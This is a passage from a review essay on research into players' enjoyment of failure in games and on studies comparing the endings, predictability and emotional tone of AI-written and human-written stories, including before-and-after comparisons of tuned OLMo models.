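| Human wins by 15 | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| Draw | 13% | 38.2 | 29% |
| Human loses by 15 | 6% | 37.5 | 30% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in the share who played again. Players who lost almost every game enjoyed it about as much as players who won every time. Deterding and Cutting then ran a similar experiment, reported in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour* (2023), in which 309 people each played five matches. Players recognised the version that aimed for a draw as the most balanced, but the balance did not change how they behaved.

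These results contradict the Wii experiments less than they seem to. Abuhamdeh and colleagues compared narrow wins with easy wins, but in the balanced version of Explorers vs Owls, 63% of players lost, usually by very little. Players might enjoy a narrow win and dislike a narrow loss, and an average over both would hide this. Cutting and colleagues add that the game was new to everyone and may have been fun enough that its difficulty did not matter in the roughly seven minutes people played.

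They also suggest that players enjoy getting better at a game, which their program prevented. Whenever someone improved, the program adjusted, and the typical player's margin hardly changed between games. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz treat this as support for the idea that learning drives enjoyment. That is possible, but the experiment included no players who were allowed to improve, so it cannot show that improving would have made the game more enjoyable.

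Easy games have done best in some large experiments. Cutting and colleagues describe a study of an online maths game in which people played longer the easier it was. The follow-up, *Is difficulty overrated?*, covered more than 20,000 play sessions. One of its experiments assigned some players a difficulty at random and let others choose. Easier was again better for players with an assigned difficulty, and moderate difficulty did best only among those who chose their own. Choosing may have made the challenge more appealing, but keener players may also have been more likely to pick a moderate level.

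Brändle and colleagues used ratings of player-built levels in three commercial games to look for an ideal difficulty. Levels of moderate difficulty were the most popular in the puzzle game Robozzle, the racing game Trackmania and the platform game Super Mario Maker. The Super Mario Maker data are the most convincing because they cover 115,032 levels and more than 32 million attempts, and because the researchers measured difficulty by how many people failed to finish. For Robozzle they had to use players' own ratings of difficulty, and people may call a level moderate because they liked it. For Trackmania they counted awards without dividing by the number of players, so moderate tracks may have received more awards just because more people played them.

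Super Mario Maker players also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones, which suggests that success is attractive in its own right. They preferred levels as hard as the creator's label had led them to expect. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed the numbers that a series of machines would produce, and could leave each machine whenever they liked. They stayed longest with machines about as unpredictable as those they had already used. This counts against the suggestion, described earlier, that players most enjoy doing better than expected. It also gives game masters a reason to describe danger accurately, because a roof that turns out to be much safer than described may disappoint a player who chose it for the risk.

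### Blame and the cost of failing

Before publishing his book on failure, Jesper Juul tested a hunch that people like a game more when they can't tell whose fault a failure was. *Fear of Failing?* (Juul, 2009) describes a game he helped build, in which the player steers a growing snake past enemies. In one version, the player lost a life after a single collision. In the other, collisions gradually shortened the snake, so no one mistake was decisive. Nine testers showed no preference for the second version, in which blame was less clear.

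Juul then put the gradual version online for 85 players, most of them men and keen gamers. Those who lost some lives but finished the game rated it higher than those who never finished and those who finished without losing a life, though the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Players who explained their failure with "I made a mistake" rated the game higher than those who said it was too hard, and this result was clearer. It is still a correlation, and the cause may run the other way, since people who like a game may be more willing to excuse it.

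Juul also cites an experiment by Ravaja and colleagues on the bowling game in Super Monkey Ball 2. Players reacted positively when they fell off the edge of the playing field, but negatively when they watched the replay of the same fall. Juul takes this as a sign that people can enjoy a failure they feel responsible for. The fall may also just have been more exciting than the replay, because players did not know it was coming.

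When Juul asked players how they could tell that a game was too easy, 36% mentioned a lack of challenge and 27% said they never had to rethink their strategy. Only 6% mentioned never failing. One player complained that they could do things they knew were wrong without being punished. The makers of Shopmania, a shop game, had deliberately made its early levels hard to lose, and players similarly complained that the first seven or eight felt like a tutorial. Some asked to skip it. Juul concludes that failure adds to a game by making the player look for another way to play.

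*In Search of Lost Time* (Juul, 2010) argues that once games allow unlimited retries, the real penalty for failure is the time the player has to spend again. Dark Souls III is famous for making that penalty large. *A Good Reason to Die* (Petralito et al., 2017) surveyed 95 of its players just after its release. Most reported positive experiences, above all of achievement and learning, which the game's difficulty and their characters' deaths made possible. However, people who buy a notoriously hard game in its first weeks are not typical players, and the study covers only a game in which characters come back to life after every death.

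### People who would rather not fail

Players distinguish failures they expect to overcome from failures that last. In *The Struggle is Spiel* (2021), Frommel, Klarkowski and Mandryk asked 182 people to describe times they had succeeded and failed in games. For many, temporary failure helped make success feel like success. Overall, participants still enjoyed success more than failure. People who liked a challenge were the most likely to feel competent and enjoy themselves even while failing.

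In *Slow down and look*, Foch and Kirman asked 244 players what failure added to their games. Players said it taught them how a game worked, gave them something to laugh about with friends, and provoked strong feelings they valued. The questions encouraged such answers by asking about failure's positive qualities, and 85% of the players had more than ten years' experience. Even so, one player who wanted to accomplish things, experiment or feel powerful felt that failure shut them out of the game: "I'm not good enough because I haven't played the game".

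Cutting and colleagues add that some communities of keen gamers treat a hard game as a proper test of merit, so their members may say they like difficulty partly because they think a real gamer should. Surveys of these groups probably overstate how much other players want to fail.

Players' behavior can also be misleading. Juul quotes the designer David Jaffe's view that players are basically lazy and take the easiest route the game allows. If so, a player may reload a saved game after every defeat and then complain that the game has no tension. Her reloading shows only that she wanted to escape that defeat. Juul also notes that people playing against each other often handicap themselves to keep a match even, rather than take the easiest route. He suspects that people playing alone expect the designer to have set the right difficulty for them.

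### Choices that change nothing

Fendt, Harrison and colleagues (2012), in *Achieving the illusion of agency*, tested whether players can tell a real choice from an empty one. They wrote a text story in which choices changed the plot, and a version in which the plot stayed the same whatever the player chose. The fixed version acknowledged each choice, then continued as planned. A player controlling a thief, for example, might choose the cellar over the roof and read a line about the damp steps, but would reach the same study either way. Players of the two versions did not differ significantly in how much agency they reported.

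Players' sense of agency seems to depend more on what they expect when they choose than on what happens later. Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues (2014), in *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices*, proposed that players feel more agency when they expect the options to lead to meaningfully different situations, and their experiment supported this. Choosing between the cellar and the roof feels weightier than choosing between two identical doors. Players form this expectation before they see the result, so a fixed plot can also give them a sense of agency, at least until they replay the story or compare playthroughs with a friend.

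Cutting and colleagues' experiment offers more evidence that feeling in control is a poor guide to actual influence. Their program steered the final score towards a target in every game, yet players reported similar, high levels of agency whether the target was a win or a loss. The players still chose their own moves, so they had some influence over how each game went, but much less over how it ended.

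Players can lose interest when their choices don't matter. For *The Role of Uncertainty in Moment-to-Moment Player Motivation*, Kumari, Deterding and Freeman (2019) interviewed 13 people about simple phone games. Most of them watched recordings of their own play and explained what had kept them going. Players stayed interested when they didn't know which option to take, as long as they believed the choice would affect something they cared about. One said there could hardly be a more meaningful choice than whether to take a risk "that might kill me". A player facing a screen almost covered in flames, with no way out, no longer wanted to play the level. Kumari and colleagues criticise an existing questionnaire for combining uncertainty about which option to take with uncertainty about whether any option matters, because they think only the first is motivating.

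Acting can also change how people experience a story whose main events are fixed. *Effects of game interactivity on perceived emotional challenge* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 people who played about 50 minutes of Fallout 4 with 14 who watched recordings of it. The hero befriends a soldier called Danse, learns that Danse is one of the artificial humans his own army exists to destroy, and is ordered to kill him. The players reported more joy, pride and emotional challenge than the viewers, and less boredom. Their hearts also beat faster during the emotional scenes. The groups were small, and some of the pride may have come from winning fights.

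Twelve of the fourteen players spared Danse, but they had to persuade his commander, who could still have executed him if they had failed. Their preference for mercy is therefore not evidence that they would have liked the story better without the order to kill him.

### From video games to a narrator's judgement

Most of these games tested skill under fixed rules, so a player who failed could usually see why and practise. In a story game, the narrator often decides how likely failure is, whether it has happened and what the player loses, so the player can blame the narrator instead of herself. One person Kumari and colleagues interviewed described feeling that "the game's decided we are going to lose now". A player whose thief falls because the narrator says so may well feel the same, and Juul's results suggest that she will like the game less. Stating the odds before she commits and showing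 her the roll should make the fall easier to accept, but none of these experiments tested that.

Deciding how much luck to include is similarly difficult. Players in Kumari and colleagues' study enjoyed a lucky break but lost interest when results seemed too random to predict. A golf player wanted to hit a perfect shot about half the time, and hated a shootout he couldn't predict at all. Tabletop players accept far more luck, perhaps because they can see the die and their skill lies in deciding when to roll it.

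Text games also have a nearly endless supply of new people, places and secrets. Kumari and colleagues found that curiosity about new content kept people playing, separately from any doubt about winning. A story in which the thief always succeeds could therefore hold a player's attention for several sessions. Cutting and colleagues found no loss of enjoyment when their program let everyone win. A twenty-minute experiment might likewise find none when the narrator cancels every failure, but still miss the boredom or suspicion that sets in after a month.

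The largest gap concerns permanent loss. When a snake loses a life or a Dark Souls hero dies, the player loses a few minutes and can try again. A player whose thief has a broken wrist, with dogs barking in the courtyard, can also still recover from the setback. But when a thief dies for good after a year of weekly sessions, the player can't undo the loss, and players' enjoyment of temporary failure gives little reason to expect them to enjoy permanent loss.

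## Comparisons of AI-written and human-written stories

Whether models write gentler stories than people do is easier to test than whether they run gentler games, because researchers can compare thousands of finished stories without recruiting players. These comparisons have found consistent differences, mainly in how stories end and how early the ending becomes obvious, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes those differences.

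### GPT-4 and unhappy endings

In the best early evidence, GPT-4 almost never wrote a story that ended badly. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out famous ones that a model might have memorised. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre and a reworded version of its title and opening situation, and asked it to write its own synopsis. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then sorted 440 synopses by how the hero's fortunes changed.

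The hero's fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the human-written film stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's stories. The hero fell, recovered and fell again in 9.3% of the films and 1.7% of GPT-4's stories. The hero's fortunes rose steadily in 4.4% of the films and 13.0% of GPT-4's stories. In both groups, the most common pattern was for the hero to get into trouble and then out of it, which happened in more than half of GPT-4's stories.

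GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did. Its heroes' emotions were calmer and more positive, and the difference grew in the second half of the story. One annotator complained that the authors were "unwilling to put characters in real risk" and that characters often settled conflicts by talking.

Tian and colleagues offered human-feedback training as "one possible explanation" for the happy endings, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training for comparison. GPT-4 was also the only model whose stories the annotators labelled.

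GPT-4 could write unhappy endings on request. When Tian and colleagues asked for particular story patterns, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time with two that end in disaster. It produced a steady fall only 33% of the time, but it did equally badly with the Cinderella pattern, which ends happily. The shortage of sad stories therefore came largely from what GPT-4 wrote by default.

### Guessing the ending a hundred times

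A story can end happily and still keep readers worried until the last page. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tried to measure how soon a story gives its ending away. Their method, called 100-Endings, has four steps:

1. Show a language model the story up to the end of a particular sentence.
2. Ask the model how the story will end, 100 separate times, with enough randomness that its answers vary.
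3. Have a second model compare each prediction with the rest of the real story and mark it as a match or a miss.
4. Record the share of misses, reveal more of the story, and repeat.

A miss rate of 0.85 means 85 of the 100 predictions were wrong. The overall score averages the miss rates between 10% and 99% of the way through the story, and the late score covers only the last fifth. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home through the snow and goes up to see her flat. With 91% of the story revealed, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong. One of these had him pull her into his arms, which never happens.

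Sui and colleagues applied the method to stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur fiction, and the ten models that then led EQ-Bench, a popular test of creative writing. Each model, including GPT-5.2, had written one unrevised story for each of 32 prompts.

| Stories | Number | Overall miss rate | Late miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateur fiction) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
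| StoryStar (amateur fiction from a public website) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 32 | 0.694 | 0.329 |

The model stories were the most predictable, especially near the end. They also resolved tension sooner, as with the guard and the cat. After a moment that made the ending harder to guess, the miss rate fell within the next ten measurements to an average of 52% of its peak in *New Yorker* stories and 23% in the model stories.

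However, GPT-5.2's late score falls between those of the two amateur collections. The widest gap is between the professional writers' scores and all the others, both human and AI.

Length also accounts for much of the late gap. The median model story had 1,102 words, while the *New Yorker* stories averaged 3,365. The last fifth of a long story leaves more room for something unexpected to happen. Sui and colleagues report the late scores separately for four ranges of length:

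| Length in words | *New Yorker* late miss rate | Models' late miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 94 to 1,070 | 0.328 (6 stories) | 0.177 (151 stories) |
| 1,070 to 1,789 | 0.325 (26 stories) | 0.222 (107 stories) |
| 1,789 to 3,125 | 0.551 (69 stories) | 0.295 (57 stories) |
| 3,125 to 4,977 | 0.687 (160 stories) | 0.307 (5 stories) |

Sui and colleagues point out that *The New Yorker* leads at every length. But if its stories had the same mix of lengths as the models' stories, their late miss rate would be about 0.37, and the gap would shrink from 0.39 to about 0.16. This estimate is rough because so few of the magazine's stories are short, but it suggests that more than half of the original gap comes from differences in story length.

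### Whether an unpredictable story is a tense one

To check the measure against human judgement, Sui and colleagues asked five humanities scholars to rate the tension of six stories from 1 to 5. Stories with higher miss rates tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.66), but with only six stories, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16). All six were AI-written, so the test provides no direct evidence about the comparison with human writers.

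Stories that were about equally unpredictable could get very different ratings for tension. The two least predictable stories had miss rates of 0.87 and 0.86, but the scholars gave the first an average tension rating of 2.6 and the second 4.8. The most predictable story, with a miss rate of 0.45, averaged 2.4, only slightly below the least predictable one.

Sui and colleagues accept that unpredictability is necessary for tension but not enough to produce it. If the merchant's roof turned into a whale, readers would be surprised, but they wouldn't have been in suspense about it. Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that events in a good plot must feel surprising when they happen and inevitable in hindsight, and a miss rate measures only the surprise.

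The score has a further problem if suspense depends on how far the next piece of news could move a reader's beliefs, as Ely and colleagues proposed. A reader who is certain of the wrong ending feels no suspense, yet a story gets a perfect score if the model makes the same wrong prediction 100 times. On their account, suspense should appear as disagreement among the predictions. Sui and colleagues had two AI judges rate how varied the sets of predictions were, and the *New Yorker* and model stories received almost the same ratings. The model may therefore be wrong more often about the magazine's stories without being more uncertain about them. But the judges used a coarse five-point scale, which might not separate small variations in detail from competing outcomes.

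The second model, which marks predictions as matches or misses, is another weak point. Human readers doing the same job agreed with one another 70.5% of the time and with the model about 63% of the time. In roughly the last third of a story, they agreed with one another most and with the model least, so the late scores deserve the least confidence. The model's instructions also let it accept a prediction with "a matching emotional arc", while the human readers had to require the same event. Under the looser rule, a vague prediction that everyone makes peace could match many quiet endings.

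The forecaster is itself a language model, so it may predict stories by other language models more easily than stories by people. Sui and colleagues used a forecaster that had not written any of the stories, which reduces this problem but does not remove it if models write in similar ways.

### Planning what to withhold

Models can keep an ending open for longer if they plan the story first. Sui and colleagues built a three-step system in which a model first breaks a well-regarded story into seven scenes and notes the technique used in each. The model then adapts that outline to a new idea, specifying what to reveal and withhold in each scene and how the stakes rise. It writes the story from this plan, with instructions that emphasize sustaining tension.

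The system raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's late miss rate from 0.137 to 0.340, compared with 0.607 for *The New Yorker*. This closed 43% of the gap, which Sui and colleagues describe as "roughly half". It closed 41% for GPT-5.2 and 26% for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the first step, in which the model studies a famous story, made no detectable difference.

One prompt asked for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop, with a quiet, ambiguous ending. In Sonnet's ordinary version, the owner warms to him, makes him tea in the back room and gets him to confide in her. Once she invites him in, most predictions of the ending are right. In the planned version, the two part without admitting any attraction, and the owner pauses over a mistake in her ledger before correcting it. The share of wrong predictions stays above 0.85 until 85% of the story has been revealed.

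The human labels make this improvement less certain. Sui and colleagues estimated what the miss rates would have been if readers had marked the predictions in the six-story sample. The ordinary stories stayed at 0.67, but the planned ones dropped from 0.69 to 0.58, which would make them more predictable than the ordinary ones. The sample had only three stories of each kind, and all five scholars found one of the planned stories the most tense. Planning probably helps some stories a great deal, but not reliably.

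### The AI judge that ranked models above *The New Yorker*

Sui and colleagues developed their measure because of an odd result from EQ-Bench, which scored GPT-5.2's stories above those from *The New Yorker*. EQ-Bench uses Claude Sonnet 4 to score stories on 22 criteria, including prose quality and emotional complexity. When Sui and colleagues included human stories, GPT-5.2 scored 83.8 out of 100 and *The New Yorker* 78.6. The amateur collections scored 60.9 and 45.8, so the scores at least separated professional writers from amateurs.

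None of the 22 criteria measures tension directly, but eight cover related qualities, such as whether the story is engaging or unsurprising. When Sui and colleagues compared stories of similar length, GPT-5.2 still led on those eight, by 83.9 to 78.4. Adding a criterion for tension might therefore not correct the ranking. A judge that scores a story after reading all of it may reward dramatic language without checking whether the ending was ever in doubt.

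AI judges may also favour AI writing in general. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which one was known to be better. The models were significantly worse at picking the better story when it was human-written and the other was AI-written than when both were AI-written. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) calls AI judges inadequate for creative writing because they cannot reliably tell good writing from bad.

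Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that a model's first draft could match fiction that professionals had revised for months and editors had selected. Ordinary readers may disagree. *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, describes a Villanova University experiment with 1,682 readers, three human stories and three AI versions of them. Readers found the AI versions more engaging, according to Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026), and could not tell which stories were AI-written, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

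Three pairs of stories are too few to support conclusions about fiction in general, and the model worked from a human plot each time. A reader can also be absorbed in a story whose ending is obvious. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a high score for an AI story as proof that the judge is faulty. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends measuring particular features of narratives instead of seeking one benchmark of quality.

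### Plots, protagonists and endings

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitised books. A model wrote a prompt of up to 120 words from each story, and five other models then wrote stories from the prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, there are 61,608 stories.

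Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, also answered 304 fixed questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time, without being told who had written it. Two people who answered a sample of the same questions agreed with the model at least as well as they agreed with each other. Some of the largest differences concern how the plot is resolved:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
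| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |

A program that used only narrative features, not style, scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy at telling human from AI stories. When Russell and colleagues had a model edit clichés and overwritten passages out of 278 Gemini stories, the program still classified almost all of them as AI-written. Stories by different models also resembled one another more than they resembled the human stories, which strengthens the suspicion that one model can predict another's endings too easily.

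Only some of these differences make the stories softer. A thief who cannot clear her brother and makes peace with that has lost badly, but her acceptance settles the reader's doubts. A thief whose own decisions settle the plot has more power than one saved by chance, but this doesn't soften the story. The AI stories also had less moral ambivalence, which can create stakes of its own because a hero may win and still have done something wrong. However, the AI stories spent slightly more time than the human-written ones making readers care about characters before putting them in serious danger.

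*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found a similar tidiness in short stories by eight models. Most human stories left something about their characters unresolved, while the models more often gave characters a definite conclusion. None of these studies measured how formidable the villains were, and they could not test whether a player's failures were cancelled, because a finished story has no player.

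The stories in StoryScope differed by model. Events escalated least in Claude's stories, which tended to end quietly and often added an epilogue. GPT's stories overturned the reader's expectations more often than the other models' (41%, against 27% to 36%) and were more likely to leave a reconciliation incomplete. Gemini's stories had the bleakest settings, with 88% rated bleak and oppressive, but also the tidiest endings. A ranking of the five models by gentleness could therefore put Gemini last or first, depending on whether it measured settings or endings.

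### Prompts written from the answers

In StoryScope, five models wrote stories from prompts that a model had based on human stories written years earlier. Each prompt was meant to convey the original story's essence, theme and style in a single paragraph. The prompts therefore gave the five models themes that readers of the original stories had to work out, which may be one reason the models' narrators explain their themes so often.

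One prompt is for an 18,000-word story about a bone specialist who helps the police with two burned bodies. In the prompt, the case challenges her detachment and changes how she sees the living and the dead. A model that follows it has to write about an inner change, but is given hardly anything that could become a subplot. The original author was free to invent both the inner change and any subplots. Some of the difference in subplots and inner resolutions may come from prompting the models this way.

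Length may also contribute to the pattern, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words, less than half the human average, and short stories have less room for subplots. But Claude and GPT wrote slightly more than the human authors, and Russell and colleagues kept a feature on their main list only if it separated human stories from those of all five models. Their program also did equally well on human and AI stories of matched length. However, they do not give the percentages in the table for stories of equal length.

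### Other explanations for the gap

Magazine editors choose a few stories from many, and many literary editors like open endings. A detective story that never named the murderer might do well on 100-Endings but frustrate its readers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studied the fiction that people request from ChatGPT and found that much of it was generic and repetitive, including fan fiction and erotica. Many of those users may want the resolution they expect, and for them *The New Yorker* is the wrong standard. The amateur collections may be a better guide to how ordinary people write.

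The human stories had also been selected and usually revised, while each model story was a single attempt, so the comparison is better evidence of how models usually write than of the best they can do. A fairer test might have a model write twenty drafts, then have an editor choose one and ask for changes. Sui and colleagues' planning system gives some indication of what that test would find, since more preparation made the endings harder to guess on their measure.

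Those habits could come from preference tuning, as Tian and colleagues guessed, but other stages of training could also produce them. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* suggests that general assistants are at a disadvantage in fiction, which has to keep questions open and delay answers. A model could learn to answer promptly from supervised fine-tuning. It could also have learned tidy plots from its pretraining data, and Liu and colleagues call for research on how pretraining affects narrative.

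Further training can change how models write. *Fabula* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers trained models on particular authors' work. In blind tests, judges with graduate-level training in writing found that the models could produce short prose in those authors' styles. The experiment tested style in short passages, so it does not show that the same training would make a long plot less predictable.

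These studies cover models only up to early 2026. 100-Endings includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and StoryScope's newest models are from the same period. Developers have since released stronger models, which may plan better without help. Figures for "AI stories" can also vary considerably with the choice of model, as GPT-5.2's late miss rate was more than twice Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Comparing GPT-4 with these later models would not reveal a trend, because Tian and colleagues used different measures and much shorter texts.

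Every model in the main comparisons had already been through post-training, so none of these results can show whether tuning made the stories tidier.

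## The same model before and after tuning

Most companies release only their finished models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, also publishes versions of its OLMo 3 models from before and after each stage of training, along with the training data. Anyone can give each version the same unfinished story and compare the results.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison of models before and after tuning in *Narrative Flattening*. When the models continued stories from *The New Yorker*, tuning cut the share of angry or hostile sentences from 47% to about 8%, compared with 20% in the human originals. Most of that drop came before preference tuning, but sentences expressing surprise or curiosity became scarce mainly during preference tuning.

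### Four versions of one model

Li and colleagues used 3,023 *New Yorker* stories from 1945 to 2019, plus 230 stories from Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar. The last two are amateur collections that also appear in the 100-Endings study. The researchers cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote five continuations from each cut, and the researchers compared these with the rest of the original story.

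The four versions are the base model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then after preference tuning by DPO, and finally after reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developer's technical report, describes each stage. For SFT, the developers assembled about 2.2 million prompts with sample answers, and replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1.

Preference tuning used about 260,000 pairs of answers, and no human rater chose between them. In roughly half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. The last stage rewarded correct maths, working code and responses that followed instructions precisely, but it also included general chat, where another model scored the answers.

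### Labelling the emotion of each sentence

Li and colleagues measured emotion with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It originally sorted Reddit comments into 28 emotions. They retrained it on sentences from literary prose that GPT-5.5 had labelled, then used it to label each sentence with its single most likely emotion. They counted anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and grouped surprise and curiosity with confusion and realisation.

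The classifier is fairly crude. When three people labelled 1,000 sentences by hand, their agreement with GPT-5.5 was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a separate test, the classifier found only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict, and GPT-5.5 had given a different label to a third of the sentences it classified as conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such mistakes narrow the measured gap between human and tuned text, because they affect both alike. But they tested the classifier on literary prose, and it may make different mistakes on the models' continuations.

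An emotion classifier labels how the prose sounds, so even a perfect one could not measure conflict in the plot. It may well label a sentence neutral when a guard politely tells the thief that she will hang at dawn, yet it may count the thief's grumbling about cold soup as conflict.

### Less anger after SFT, less surprise after preference tuning

The table gives the percentage of sentences with each kind of emotion in the *New Yorker* continuations. It leaves out a small group of other emotions, such as amusement and pride.

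| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

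Conflict fell by 39 percentage points between the base model and the finished one. About 36 points of that drop (93%) had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference tuning removed another 2.2 points, and the last stage removed 0.7.

After SFT, the model still wrote more sentences of surprise and curiosity than the human authors did. Preference tuning then cut them by almost half, to well below the human level. These emotions probably have more to do with narrative tension than anger does, since a character who wonders who is on the roof gives the reader something to wonder about too.

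Preference tuning had its clearest effect when the models had most of the story left to write. In continuations that began 40% of the way through, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 42.5% of the SFT version's sentences, close to the human authors' 42.0%. After preference tuning, they made up 22.6%.

Tuning did not make the stories nicer in every respect. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, and the finished model wrote more sad and fearful sentences than the human authors did. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, from outside *The New Yorker*, a human author ends a snorkelling trip with a bell that calls everyone back to the boat for lunch. The finished model's version adds a danger. A shadow slides across the sand and the snorkeller freezes, but the shadow dissolves within a few sentences. A count of fearful sentences would include this danger but would not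 show how quickly it passed.

### A base model with too much conflict

The 93% figure is measured from an unusually high baseline, because the base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors. Li and colleagues suggest this is because emotionally charged genres are over-represented in web text. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also averaged about 41 words per sentence (498 words in 12 sentences), compared with 16 for the human authors. Since each sentence gets one label, a single angry phrase could cause a long, rambling sentence to be labelled as conflict.

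The temperature setting may have made this worse. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and Li and colleagues set it to 1.2 for every version. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives 1.0 as the recommended temperature for the smaller OLMo 3 base model. Some of the 47% may therefore come from disorderly text that a reader would not miss.

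Human text is a steadier reference point than the base model, whose score was inflated. The finished model's conflict score was 12.3 points below the human level, and the SFT version's was already 9.4 points below it. By this measure, about three quarters of the shortfall existed before preference tuning, which still suggests that SFT was the main source of the drop in angry sentences.

Li and colleagues also say that conflict, surprise and neutral narration all ended farther from the human level than they were in the base model. Their figures support this only for neutral narration, and only narrowly. Conflict went from 27 points above the human level to 12 points below it, so tuning brought the model closer to human writers on that measure.

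In the amateur stories, the base model had no such excess of conflict, and preference tuning accounted for more of the fall:

| Collection | Human | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Finished model | Share of fall before preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 93% |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63% |
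| StoryStar | 9.9% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 29% |

The StoryStar figures come from only 100 stories, and the changes are small. But the base model came closest to the human level of conflict in this collection, and most of the fall there happened during preference tuning. The 93% figure comes from the collection in which the base model behaved most strangely, so it is a poor basis for general claims about OLMo.

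### A change of prompt and three other model families

The prompts also differed. The base model's prompt contained only the story so far, while the tuned versions' prompts added an instruction to continue it to its conclusion, in the same style and at a stated length. Any difference between the base model and the SFT version could therefore come from the instruction rather than the training.

To check this, Li and colleagues put the same instruction in front of the story for the base model. It made almost no difference in the amateur collections. In the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, about a quarter of the way to the SFT version's 36.5%. Surprise and curiosity rose, so conflict fell by more than 10 points. SFT itself therefore accounts for at most about 26 points of the 36-point drop in conflict. The check also left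 out chat formatting, which may have its own effect. The three tuned versions all received the same prompt, so none of this affects the estimate for preference tuning.

Li and colleagues then compared base and tuned versions of models from three other developers. They had no intermediate versions of these models, so they could not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. The table shows the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in *New Yorker* continuations. The human figures vary because the researchers did not use the same set of stories for every model.

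| Model | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |

Tuning lowered the share of these sentences in every model family, including in the amateur collections. Qwen, Llama and Gemma ended within about two points of the human authors, while OLMo ended at half their level. In the amateur collections, tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma still wrote more of these sentences than people did, and Llama wrote more than twice as many as the StoryStar authors. The decrease seems to be general, but the drop far below human writing seems specific to OLMo. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma families date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

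The only readers involved were the three people who labelled sentences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone would find the tuned continuations less gripping, and they make no claim about quality. They also note that the human opening anchors each continuation's tone and topic. A model that has to invent its own story, or run a game over many turns, might soften more than these figures suggest.

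### Why so many stories have a lighthouse keeper

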